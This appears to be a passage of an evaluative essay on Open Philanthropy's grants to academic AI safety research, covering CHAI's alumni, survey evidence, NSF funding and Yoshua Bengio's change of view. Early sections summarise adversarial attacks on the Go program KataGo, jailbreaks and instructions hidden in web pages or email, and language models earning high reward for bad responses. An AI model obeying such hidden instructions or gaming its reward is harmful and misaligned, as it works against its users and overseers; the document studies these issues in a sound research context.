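All three adversaries in the table captured rings, in slightly different shapes. People find these variations easy to handle, but the programs had apparently not learned the general idea. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo, getting it to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevented it from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo used less search, though still enough to play at a superhuman level.

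The repairs did increase the computing needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, an adversary developed from an early version of the original adversary won 81 percent of games against a program using moderate search, but only 4 percent when the program searched eight times as much. Learning to defend against any one known attack also took little computing. Tseng and colleagues suggested that a Go program might become fully secure if developers could find enough different attacks to train it on. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

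The researchers suspected that self-play was the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its blind spots. Neither Go paper names Open Philanthropy as a funder. Three of the second paper's five authors worked for the nonprofit FAR.AI and used its unrestricted funds, but the paper does not list the donors of those funds.

### Language models

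Go should be an easier case than language, because a Go player has a limited number of legal moves while a chatbot user can type almost anything. Tseng and colleagues noted in 2024 that large language models also failed badly on adversarial inputs. Attackers can word a request so that a model gives help it should refuse, which is called a jailbreak. They can also hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

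Defenses for language models have had much the same history as defenses for image classifiers. In October 2025, a team that included Tramèr reported breaking 12 recent defenses, most of them with attacks that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Their developers had reported that attacks almost never worked against most of them. The problem matters more as language models become agents that can send messages, run programs and spend money, because a successful attack can then cause unwanted actions as well as bad answers.

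### Ordinary machine learning under a new name?

A skeptic could argue that this was ordinary machine learning research labeled as safety research. Many researchers were already studying adversarial examples before the grants. Liang and Tramèr were working on reliability before Open Philanthropy funded them directly, and a rival group produced certified defenses at about the same time. Companies that sell image recognition or medical software have their own reasons to want reliable products. None of the Stanford experiments involved a system with goals, let alone one that might resist correction.

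Open Philanthropy wanted its grant to Liang to bring in younger researchers, make technical progress, and help establish AI safety as a field. The objection matters most for the last of these aims, since relabeled work would make the field look larger without adding much to it.

This research exposed failures that average test scores hide. A developer who saw only the network's 97.3 percent score on birds would not have suspected that it misidentified four in ten pictures from one group, and one who saw only KataGo's record would have had even less reason for concern. Someone deciding whether to trust an advanced system will face the same difficulty, since its record may be excellent until an unusual situation arises or an opponent finds a weakness.

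Reliability also affects whether a machine learns the right goal. When the reward model used in RLHF is wrong, the language model can get a high score for a bad response, much as the Go adversary won by leading KataGo into positions it evaluated incorrectly. Russell's approach also requires reliable learned systems, because a machine cannot infer what people want if it misidentifies what they are doing.

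The objection therefore casts more doubt on what the grants added than on whether the subject matters. The study of neglected groups supports the reply and credits Open Philanthropy directly. The Go studies support it more dramatically, but they are connected to Open Philanthropy indirectly, through CHAI and the people who worked there. The certified defenses were mathematical progress, but a proof about small changes to handwritten digits falls far short of a guarantee about an advanced AI system, and other researchers were already close to similar results.

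## The people the grants trained, and what would have happened anyway

Students were first authors on most of the Berkeley and Stanford papers, and several of them now run their own labs or nonprofits. For a funder that wanted to build a field, these people may matter more than the papers. But many of them came to Berkeley before CHAI existed, and some had chosen AI safety before they joined it, so the grants cannot explain all of their careers.

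### How the money became training

By September 2020, four years after its launch, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and a staff of five. It also had about 30 graduate students and postdocs, roughly 25 of them PhD students. A record six new PhD students had just arrived to work with Russell and Dragan.

The launch grant cannot have paid for all 25 students. Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost more than $60,000 a year, so 25 would cost at least $1.5 million, but the grant averaged $1.11 million a year. CHAI spent only about $1.65 million in total in 2020, including on staff and postdocs. Fellowships, teaching jobs and the professors' other grants must have covered many of the students. For example, *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) notes that Alyssa Li Dayan, one of Russell's students, had a Hertz Foundation fellowship.

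Even students with other funding got training and contact with other researchers from CHAI. In his 2020 report, Russell described two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary. Visiting speakers included Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Catherine Olsson, formerly of OpenAI. CHAI's professors had taught three graduate courses. The first, in spring 2016, came before the grant. The second, in 2018, covered the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, and Russell taught the third in 2020 with two philosophers and an economist. Students helped teach the courses. They also chose and supervised interns, and said both jobs improved their own work.

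The students put more weight on the informal side of CHAI. They advised one another, argued, and shared a building with the rest of Berkeley's large AI lab. Their view is plausible, since a student working alone on an unusual subject has nobody nearby to point out mistakes. But this kind of help makes the effect of the money hard to trace, because informal conversations leave no record.

CHAI also employed research engineers. Cody Wild, who joined in 2018, co-wrote the paper on simulated robots and strange opponents with five others. Steven Wang was a Berkeley undergraduate who became a CHAI intern, worked on extensions of inverse reward design, and then stayed as an engineer. In 2021 Wild left for Google and Wang left for a master's degree at ETH Zurich (CHAI, 2021).

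According to Russell, the PhD admissions committee for Berkeley's AI lab had noticed more applicants mentioning CHAI in their statements. He gave no numbers, and several CHAI professors sat on the committee. Applicants also have a reason to mention a center at the university they want to attend. The trend suggests that CHAI had become well known among prospective students, but it doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have studied something else.

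### Where CHAI's students went

In September 2026, CHAI's *Our People* page listed 22 alumni, 15 of them former PhD students. The table groups those 15 by listed job and by when they began their degrees.

| Destination | Began before 2016 | Began in 2016 | Began later | No start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities (3) | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fisac (Princeton) | | | |
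| Companies (6) | Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind) | Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) | Smitha Milli (Meta), Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Olivia Watkins (OpenAI) | |
| Nonprofits (5) | | Vael Gates (FAR.AI) | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | Daniel Filan (MATS), Lawrence Chan (METR) |
| Other (1) | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) | | | |

All five nonprofit jobs are in AI safety. Gleave founded FAR.AI, which has continued the research on Go programs, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. MATS trains new safety researchers, and Chan tests language models at METR.

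Only two of the six people at companies have jobs that are clearly about safety. Shah works on DeepMind's technical safety team and Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team. Milli studies how systems such as Twitter's ranking algorithm affect people. Dennis works on generating training environments automatically, which could make AI systems more reliable but is also useful for building more capable ones. Kurutach went to a self-driving car company.

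At least seven of the 15 moved into jobs devoted to AI safety. The count rises to ten with the three professors, whose research overlaps heavily with CHAI's. Fisac still works on the center's original question, since he co-wrote the 2026 paper on how a person can correct a robot that starts with the wrong idea.

The professors have begun to train others. Stephen Casper worked with CHAI and then became Hadfield-Menell's PhD student at MIT, according to the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*. Erdem Biyik earned his PhD under Sadigh at Stanford, came to CHAI as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan, and is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. Dragan was already a Berkeley professor when CHAI opened and remains on its faculty list.

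The alumni list has gaps. Andrea Bajcsy is missing, although Russell counted her among CHAI's recent graduates in 2023 and reported that she had become a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Some entries are years out of date. Hadfield-Menell's still lists his July 2021 start at MIT as upcoming.

First jobs can also mislead evaluators. In 2022, they would have made CHAI look more like a source of academics than it turned out to be. Russell's 2022 report named six places where departing researchers had found jobs. Four were universities, but two of the four people who took those jobs have since left academic work. CHAI (2021) had announced that Gilbert would join Cornell Tech and that Gates would go to Stanford to study AI researchers. Gilbert now runs a company, and Gates is head of community at FAR.AI.

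### Stanford, Montreal and the fellowship

The other grants supported far fewer people. Liang's main grant paid for about three students at a time. Adding up the people each grant supported would count Aditi Raghunathan twice, because she was both Liang's student and a 2018 fellow. Hendrycks could also be counted twice, because CHAI lists him as an alumnus and he published with Steinhardt, whose 2019 grant was for students at Berkeley.

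David Krueger worked on reliability in Montreal while Bengio's institute had its first Open Philanthropy grant. By 2022 he was leading a university lab with seven students, and a year later CHAI counted him as an affiliate. Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage careers like his in Montreal, though the grant may not have funded him or drawn him to the subject.

The gift to Boneh and Tramèr probably had very little effect on the direction of Tramèr's career, because he was already working on attacks and defenses, and he still was in 2025. The first fellows, such as Noam Brown and Raghunathan, also had established interests and strong records, so most of them would probably have had successful careers without the fellowship.

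Later support may have mattered more to individuals. Cassidy Laidlaw, who led the *Minecraft* project, held one of the fellowships. An Open Philanthropy early-career grant paid for Milli's postdoc, though she had already spent her PhD on closely related questions.

### Who was already interested

CHAI's best-known graduates are some of the weakest evidence that the launch grant changed anyone's career. Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Sadigh had all begun their PhDs by 2013. Hadfield-Menell had already published his paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and he would very likely have written a thesis on much the same subject without the grant. It may have given him more colleagues and less reason to worry about money.

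Fisac became interested in Russell's ideas during the spring 2016 course. Sadigh came from another Berkeley lab and met the group through a project with Dragan. She finished her PhD in 2017, so she could have spent at most a little over a year at the center as a student. In 2016, Filan and three other researchers studied whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own program to give itself easier goals.

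Of the 13 PhD students with known start dates, eight had begun by the end of 2016. Even those who started that fall would normally have applied the previous winter, months before Open Philanthropy recommended the grant. None of the eight can have come to Berkeley because of the grant, although CHAI may have influenced what they did there.

In his 2020 report, Russell gave these careers more weight, presenting Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Shah as alumni likely to make substantial contributions to alignment. He counted 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016, and 12 of Fisac's 21, as directly related to CHAI's goals. The counts are useful evidence that both stayed close to the subject, but CHAI decided which papers were related. It also included students trained by its professors as well as by the center itself, so it could be credited with people Dragan would have taught anyway.

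The report was also written partly for supporters. CHAI depended mainly on gifts, and Open Philanthropy renewed its main grant to CHAI less than four months after the report's date. Such a document is unlikely to include much about students who lost interest or would have done the same work elsewhere.

Still, a student interested in a subject may have nowhere to study it. Dewey described this problem in 2017, when few professors could supervise a thesis on alignment. Without new money, Russell could have supervised a few students on his existing grants, but he would have had trouble offering them the same seminars, engineers and large group of peers. The grant more plausibly made a difference to the center as a whole than to Hadfield-Menell or Fisac.

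### People who changed subject

Shah's case is more persuasive. He began a PhD in 2014 on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) under the programming languages researcher Ras Bodik. In fall 2017, at the start of his fourth year, he joined CHAI and switched to AI safety. Most students who change subject that late need a new supervisor and may lose years of work.

CHAI does not seem to have persuaded him that AI safety mattered, since by its own account he was already convinced when he joined. It let him act on that conviction without leaving his degree. Without CHAI, he might have finished his original thesis and moved into safety afterward, or left to join a nonprofit. In either case, the grant would account for about three years of his work and a better start, but not for his whole career.

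In those three years, Shah led the experiments on human biases and on what a robot can learn from an intact vase, and helped with the cooking study. He also started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of new research. By 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers and a team of 12, and had summarized nearly 1,500 papers. If he would otherwise have stayed in programming languages until 2020, much of this work would not exist or would have come later.

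Dennis and Toyer may be similar cases. Dennis worked in theoretical computer science before he joined CHAI. Toyer worked on tracking human bodies in video and on automated planning as an undergraduate in Australia. He arrived in 2018, two years after the grant, and now works on safety at OpenAI. He fits the path Open Philanthropy had in mind better than CHAI's more famous graduates. But his undergraduate projects are weak evidence of what he wanted to study next, and he might have applied to Berkeley because he already cared about safety.

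Other influences also drew people into AI safety during these years. Wang became interested in the subject after reading a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their work, and CHAI then gave him a job in it. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours could both reasonably claim part of the credit for what he did there.

The grants may have brought some people into AI safety sooner, even if they would have entered the field eventually. Russell called the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a turning point in public attention to AI. By then Shah had been at DeepMind for about two years, and Gleave was close to finishing his PhD. Someone who entered the field only because of ChatGPT would have been just beginning. If experienced people were scarce after 2022, a few years' head start could be quite valuable, although its value can't be measured reliably.

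### Outside judgments of value for money

The cost of each additional researcher depends heavily on how many would have done the work anyway. If the $5,555,550 launch grant produced three people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, it cost about $1.9 million per person. If it produced ten, it cost about $560,000 per person. Both figures exclude the value of the research itself, the benefit of people starting earlier than they otherwise would have, and what other funders spent.

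Private donors had the narrower problem of deciding whether CHAI needed more money. One donor, writing under a pseudonym, published a long and unusually thorough review of AI safety organizations every year from 2016 to 2021. The donor read a large share of the year's papers, compared each organization's output with its budget, and disclosed past ties to MIRI and Open Philanthropy.

In 2017 the reviewer thought CHAI's research was good and its team promising, but gave it nothing because it was not looking for more money. The reviewer gave most of that year's donations to MIRI and a small institute that studied global catastrophes. By 2020 the reviewer thought that, of the groups doing first-class technical research, CHAI could most credibly use more funding, and planned to give it a significant donation. The reviewer's two reservations were that Shah was leaving and that academic groups sometimes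 drifted away from the main problem.

On one count of citations to technical AI safety research from 2016 to 2020, CHAI came second among organizations and MIRI third, although MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2020, more than four times as much as CHAI. But MIRI had decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private, so the count left out much of its work. CHAI's budget also understated the cost of its papers, because universities and other funders paid many of the people who wrote them.

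Judging organizations by comparing this year's papers with this year's spending also leaves out the researchers a university group trains. The reviewer counted Shah's departure as a loss to CHAI, while remarking that it was probably good for the world. For a funder interested in field-building, a trained researcher who moves to DeepMind is one of the results it paid for.

The reviewer complained mainly that much academic work had little to do with catastrophic risk. CHAI's researchers also studied nearer-term problems, which the reviewer thought less important. Work that made present systems safer without addressing the larger problem might even do harm by speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI. A paper written mostly at Oxford addressed the danger that a trained system might develop goals of its own. In 2021 the reviewer criticized it for never using the usual term for that danger, although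 a blog post about the same work explained the connection clearly. The paper's lead author, Michael Cohen, later became a postdoc at CHAI.

A related argument for funding MIRI was that nobody else would do its research. Companies that make self-driving cars or assistants for games such as *Minecraft* will run into some safety problems early and have to solve them, but they have no such reason to study the foundations of rational agency. This is a fair point, and it weakens the case for funding some of the reliability research. It applies less to assistance games, since companies had shown little interest in them.

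Defenders of academic research answered that outsiders should judge it by its technical content. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, argued that some work by people with no interest in catastrophic risk was more relevant to it than work by people motivated by it. If this is right, sorting people into safety researchers and others by their stated motives will miss some of the useful ones. The count of seven safety jobs among CHAI's alumni would also be less reliable, because it is based on job descriptions. Another commenter pointed out that academics found the forum's posts hard to follow, much as forum readers struggled with academic papers.

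A donor who counted Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can as three separate endorsements of CHAI would be counting some of the same judgment more than once. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, named CHAI as one of four organizations to support to benefit the long-term future, according to the EA Forum. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, also covered CHAI in its advice on AI. Townsend (2021) explained in *Research notes for "Beneficial artificial intelligence"* that this advice drew mainly on the work of Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge.

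Townsend was unsure how much additional donations to CHAI would reduce the risk from misaligned AI, both because the problem might be intractable and because a lack of money might not be what limited CHAI. CHAI's reserves give some support to the second doubt, since they covered roughly two years of spending in 2018 and about 1.8 years at the end of 2020. But a center that takes on students for five or six years has good reason to keep a large reserve. The second doubt also applies more to extra donations in 2021 than to the original grant, without which Russell might not have opened the center.

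### What a proper comparison would need

A better test would start with everyone who entered a funded group, including interns and students who later left the subject. CHAI's alumni page cannot be used for this because it omits at least one successful graduate and may omit less successful ones. An evaluator would also need to know who paid for each student, for how long, and what the student planned to study before joining. PhD application statements would help establish those plans, but universities keep them confidential.

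The evaluator would then need similar people who did not get the money. Students in other AI departments are a poor match, since those who chose Berkeley may have cared more about safety from the start. A forum commenter proposed comparing CHAI with groups in Oxford and at DeepMind to learn whether location affected the quality of research. The pseudonymous reviewer replied that there were too few organizations and the data were too messy. The same objections apply to comparing funded centers with unfunded ones.

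The fellowship offers a more promising test. Open Philanthropy could compare the 2018 winners with the applicants who narrowly missed selection, who would have been nearly as strong and presumably had similar interests. Reviewers who did not know which applicants had won could judge how relevant each person's research was to AI safety five or more years later. The comparison would also account for the field's general growth, because both groups would have lived through it.

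With only seven fellows, the result would be weak. Suppose four of the seven ended up working on safety, compared with two of seven near misses. If the fellowship had no effect, chance would still put at least four of those six people among the fellows about 30 percent of the time. Adding the classes of 2020, 2021 and 2022 would bring the number of fellows to 32, and chance would produce a gap of the same proportions much less often.

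The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition could provide a similar test for professors, since it turned most applicants away. An evaluator could compare the students of professors who narrowly won with the students of professors who narrowly lost. The large grants to Russell, Liang and Bengio have no such comparison group, because Open Philanthropy found the professors through conversations and did not publish a list of people it had considered and turned down. Open Philanthropy could have asked each student on arrival what they would be doing without the grant. The answers would have been imperfect, but more useful than trying to reconstruct the students' plans ten years later.

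## Whether the grants made AI safety respectable

Open Philanthropy hoped its grants would help make AI safety a normal subject within the profession, and CHAI shared that hope. In his 2020 report, Russell listed "legitimacy building" among the center's four goals for its dealings with other researchers. He reasoned that if CHAI's members were open about wanting to reduce the risks from AI, others would find it easier to publish on the same subject and seek funding for it. The profession became more accepting of safety research after 2016, but it is much less clear that the grants caused the change.

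### How CHAI sought legitimacy

CHAI sent most of its papers to selective mainstream conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML in machine learning. Russell did not want CHAI's ideas to stay inside "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". Reviewers who accepted a CHAI paper endorsed its technical quality but not necessarily the worry behind it. Still, the paper then appeared alongside other good work in the field. In 2020 a CHAI paper on modeling human behavior won the best technical paper award at a leading conference on human-robot interaction.

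CHAI also helped at least one of MIRI's ideas reach an academic journal. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two computer programs could cooperate by examining each other, even with limited computing power. Each program would cooperate if it verified that the other would, which seems to require an endless series of checks. The result was hard to state rigorously enough for peer review. Andrew Critch began the proof at MIRI, took it through review at CHAI, and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

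Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (October 2019) for the public and for other AI researchers. He wanted researchers to see safety as central to AI's own intellectual tradition rather than as a concern of outsiders. Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Bengio called it essential reading. Endorsements like these help a subject's reputation, but Bengio's later account of his own reaction shows that they may reveal little about a researcher's priorities.

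The textbook could reach far more people. By 2020, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The fourth edition, which Russell and Peter Norvig published that year, explains the dangers of the standard model, sets out CHAI's alternative and covers most of the technical work behind it. Students who have never heard of CHAI can now learn its ideas in an introductory course, if the instructor covers those pages. Russell had been arguing for years that AI posed risks, so he might have added a discussion of them without the grant, but he would have had less research to describe.

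Russell also advised officials at the United Nations, the European Commission and several national governments. In the first five months of 2023 he attended a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street and met the staff of three US senators, according to his report for that year. The grant probably accounts for little of this access. He was already speaking at Davos and to a US intelligence agency before CHAI opened, and officials may have sought him out more because of his textbook than because he directed the center.

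CHAI's annual workshop brought together people who already worked on AI risk and some newcomers. It grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020. The growth partly reflects how many people CHAI chose to invite, since it drew up the list from earlier participants' recommendations. The 2020 workshop was also online because of the pandemic, so nobody had to travel.

Just over half of the 2020 participants reported that the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. This is weak evidence because the participants judged the effect themselves. Russell did not say how many answered, describe the changes or check whether they lasted. Most invitees were probably already interested in the subject, so the workshop may have done more to redirect safety researchers than to persuade skeptics.

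### Surveys of the profession

The best evidence from outside CHAI comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions from a 2016 survey and again went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a third round, held in 2023 with a similar group.

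| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | | 48% | 38% |
| Average estimate of that chance | | 14% | 9% |

Support for safety research rose by 20 percentage points before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI Impacts had run its second survey between June and August that year. Over the next year, public attention to AI risk grew enormously, but support rose by only one point. The average estimated probability of an extremely bad outcome fell, although answers to questions specifically about extinction hardly changed.

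This timing is consistent with CHAI and other early academic groups having changed opinion, but also with several other explanations. AI systems became far more capable between 2016 and 2022, and companies put them into products whose failures everyone could see. Many of the 2022 respondents had probably entered the field since 2016, so the average could have changed without anyone changing their mind. Another group surveyed researchers in 2019, but it reworded many of the questions, so its results cannot show exactly when opinion shifted.

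The question also defined safety research broadly, to include making systems easier to interpret, proving that they meet a specification, and studying policy, as well as long-term existential risk. Someone could want more work on the first three without sharing Russell's main concern.

The 2023 survey asked about that concern more directly, summarizing Russell's argument that an advanced machine would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Forty-one percent of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13 percent put it among the most important in the field. Alignment had become a respectable subject for most of the profession, though not a priority. Most respondents thought the problem was harder than others in AI, but they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on at the time.

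Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in the 2023 survey, and some skeptics chose not to. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. This bias would matter less for the trend if it were equally strong in every survey. But if skeptics became more likely to decline between 2016 and 2022, some of the 20-point rise would reflect who answered rather than a change in opinion.

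A larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found less interest in catastrophe. Most of the researchers' worries were not existential, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by Karanam, a member of the survey team. AI Impacts, the rival group, replied in its *FAQ* that the larger survey had a response rate of only 4 percent and had apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. The two findings are compatible in any case, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance when asked for a number and still think first of disinformation or lost jobs.

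*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning about the subject might make people more worried, which would support CHAI's case for outreach, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it.

### New professors and new centers

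As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person to win a faculty job at a major university with a job talk focused on misalignment and CHAI's alternative to the standard model. The people at MIT who hired him had no duty to promote CHAI, and hiring a professor is a much larger commitment than answering a survey question. Their decision is therefore fairly good evidence that a young researcher could now build an academic career on the subject.

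CHAI also hoped to encourage new centers at Toronto, Stanford, Princeton and MIT. In 2020, Toronto professors were preparing a proposal for a $12 million to $24 million institute on AI safety and governance. Stanford already had an AI safety center, with former CHAI student Dorsa Sadigh as a co-director. For Princeton and MIT, Russell mainly listed professors who might be interested. Someone with a CHAI connection was involved at all four universities, so these plans are better evidence that CHAI's network had spread than that other departments were taking up the subject independently.

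### Public money for safety research

In 2014, Russell told GiveWell that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) might pay for safety research once the field had a framework and some results. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022 with money from an NSF program. The workshop's 51 participants included specialists in programming languages, control theory and safety engineering, as well as philosophers, lawyers and government representatives.

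A much larger commitment followed in February 2023, when NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) announced a competition worth $20 million over two years, with grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were NSF's partners in the program, and Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for it, a quarter of the planned total. NSF was willing to lend its name to safety research and provide much of the money, which looks like the public support Russell had predicted, but the government had not taken over from the private funder.

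Open Philanthropy helped create the competition, but NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and the other donor could only observe the process and read unsigned reviews, and their employees could not take part in any proposal.

The program covered a broad, fairly conventional kind of safety. Its examples of undesirable behavior included systems that competently pursue unintended goals, which is close to Russell's concern. But the program excluded research on defending systems against attackers, the subject of Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift to Stanford. NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Several dealt with self-driving cars, robots or power systems, and a Harvard project studied the near- and long-term safety of generative AI. Engineers had worried about the safety of cars and power systems long before anyone funded CHAI, so the awards are weaker evidence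 of alignment research's standing than the program's name might suggest.

### The case of Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio is the most obvious candidate for an eminent researcher whose mind the grants may have changed. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. Open Philanthropy funded his group in 2017, and in 2023 he became one of the most prominent scientists to warn that AI might drive humanity extinct. The order of events alone does not show that the grant influenced him.

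Bengio started out as a skeptic. One forum commenter remembered finding him "pretty dismissive" of the issue at a conference around 2014. In January 2016 he told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were grossly overestimating progress in AI. Machines did improve themselves, he said, but very slowly and in very specialized ways. He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences, but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

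By then David Krueger was already trying to interest Bengio in AI safety. Krueger had done his master's degree under Bengio and went on to a PhD under Aaron Courville at the same institute. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a 2016 forum discussion of the Knight interview, Krueger wrote that he had talked with Bengio about the subject several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". Krueger also ran meetings on AI safety in Montreal. A commenter in *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 discussion, credited him with a significant part in getting Bengio more interested.

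Bengio remembers the conversations differently. He told Lovely, in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, that he "didn't really pay too much attention" to Krueger's concerns because dangerous AI seemed far away. Both memories could be accurate if Krueger persuaded him to stop dismissing the subject but not to worry about it.

In January 2017 Bengio attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, where Russell was a co-chair. Afterward, in Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017), Bengio agreed that he had not thought as much about AI safety before. He found Russell's presentation "pretty inspiring". He said the conference had been useful "in the context of doing this grant" and for getting to know a community that was new to him.

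He did not name the grant, but Open Philanthropy announced $2.4 million for his institute six months later, so he was probably working on the proposal for that grant. If so, the prospect of funding gave him a practical reason to learn about AI safety before he received any. This is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced him, though it concerns only what he studied in 2017 and not his beliefs in 2023.

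Bengio recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019, and that it made him more aware that people might lose control of a superhuman system. He understood the argument intellectually, but it did not change his basic belief that AI research was on a good path. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He was glad that some people studied safety and was "quite content to continue" on his own course. His group was in the middle of its four-year safety grant at the time.

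ChatGPT changed his mind. At first he looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He had also been working for two years on a method he thought might supply some of the reasoning neural networks still lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and began to read more about safety. He concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable.

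That spring he signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May he said he was "pretty much aligned" with the concerns of Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely (Fortune, 2023). In November 2023 he took charge of an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organization, according to OODA Loop's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*.

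Bengio's account of his change of mind does not mention the Open Philanthropy grant, but this is weak evidence, since few scientists would name a grant as a reason for a belief. His description of his views in 2019, two years into the grant, is stronger evidence. He still considered the main danger remote and was working to make AI more capable. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had found "significant overlap" between his perspective and its own. They may well have agreed that the problem was real, but they disagreed about its urgency much more than Open Philanthropy seems to have realized.

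The grant may still have made a smaller difference by keeping some safety research going near Bengio. When he took up the subject seriously in 2023, he had people to consult. In his account, he thanks Krueger and Sören Mindermann, who had written about inverse reward design with students at CHAI. But Krueger had arrived before the grant, and Bengio could easily have found other experts.

### ChatGPT and other rival causes

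ChatGPT and GPT-4 clearly mattered most to Bengio, but judging by AI Impacts' surveys, they seem to have affected the average researcher much less. That makes sense if the surveys mainly measured whether researchers thought safety research deserved respect, since most of the profession already thought so by the summer of 2022. Bengio thought so by 2019, and later changed his estimate of how much time was left.

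Bengio told Lovely that perhaps 0.1 percent of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to existential risk and that perhaps 5 percent did by late 2023. He laughed as he gave the figures, which are plainly guesses.

Bengio has also suggested that some researchers had been worried all along. He told University Affairs, in *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'*, that many did not speak up for fear of being judged, and that he saw a radical shift after the 2023 open letter. Karnofsky had described the same fear in 2016, and the grants were partly meant to reduce it. If Bengio is right, they did not reduce it enough for many people to speak publicly. Progress at companies, followed by warnings from Hinton and Bengio, probably did more to reduce it.

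FLI also has a strong claim to credit. Its first grants came a year before CHAI opened, and it held the conference that introduced Bengio to the safety community. But Open Philanthropy had helped pay for those grants, and Russell had helped run FLI's conferences. FLI's influence is hard to separate from Open Philanthropy's because many of the same people were involved.

### Did one donor tilt the universities?

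Some critics object that Open Philanthropy had too much influence. In July 2023 The Washington Post reported that donors with ties to effective altruism, Open Philanthropy above all, had helped draw students at Stanford and other elite universities into work on the risk that AI might destroy humanity. Critics feared that this speculative risk would distract from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that AI safety had become a close-knit community whose forums, forecasts and prize competitions reinforced one another, and whose members carried its assumptions into companies, universities and government.

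The funding of CHAI supports part of this criticism. Open Philanthropy gave nearly all the money CHAI received from its three best-documented donors, and it chose professors largely because they shared its view of what mattered. The NSF program raises a related concern, because $5 million from a private donor helped direct a larger amount of public money toward a subject the donor had chosen.

The criticism fits the early university grants less well in other respects. The Post wrote mostly about student groups and programs, many of them newer than the grants to Russell, Liang and Bengio. Those grants paid for a good deal of research on failures in existing systems, such as image classifiers that do badly on rare groups. CHAI also studied how social media systems affect their users, and Russell campaigned against autonomous weapons. Bengio's institute was already well funded. While he held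 the grant, he also led work on responsible AI for an international partnership.

AI researchers as a whole do not seem to have turned very far away from social harms. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86 percent of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same of AI worsening economic inequality. Two CHAI students, Shah and Dennis, came from other branches of computer science, so neither gave up research on discrimination to join. These are only two cases, and they don't show whether other students would have studied social harms with similar support.

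Bengio rejects the choice between addressing existential risk and addressing present harms such as disinformation and human rights violations. He told Lovely that the same regulations could deal with both. He also argued that scientists must speculate about dangers that have not yet occurred, since waiting for statistics about human extinction would be absurd. His institute took Open Philanthropy's money, so he is not neutral, but his work on the social effects of AI began well before he became worried about extinction.

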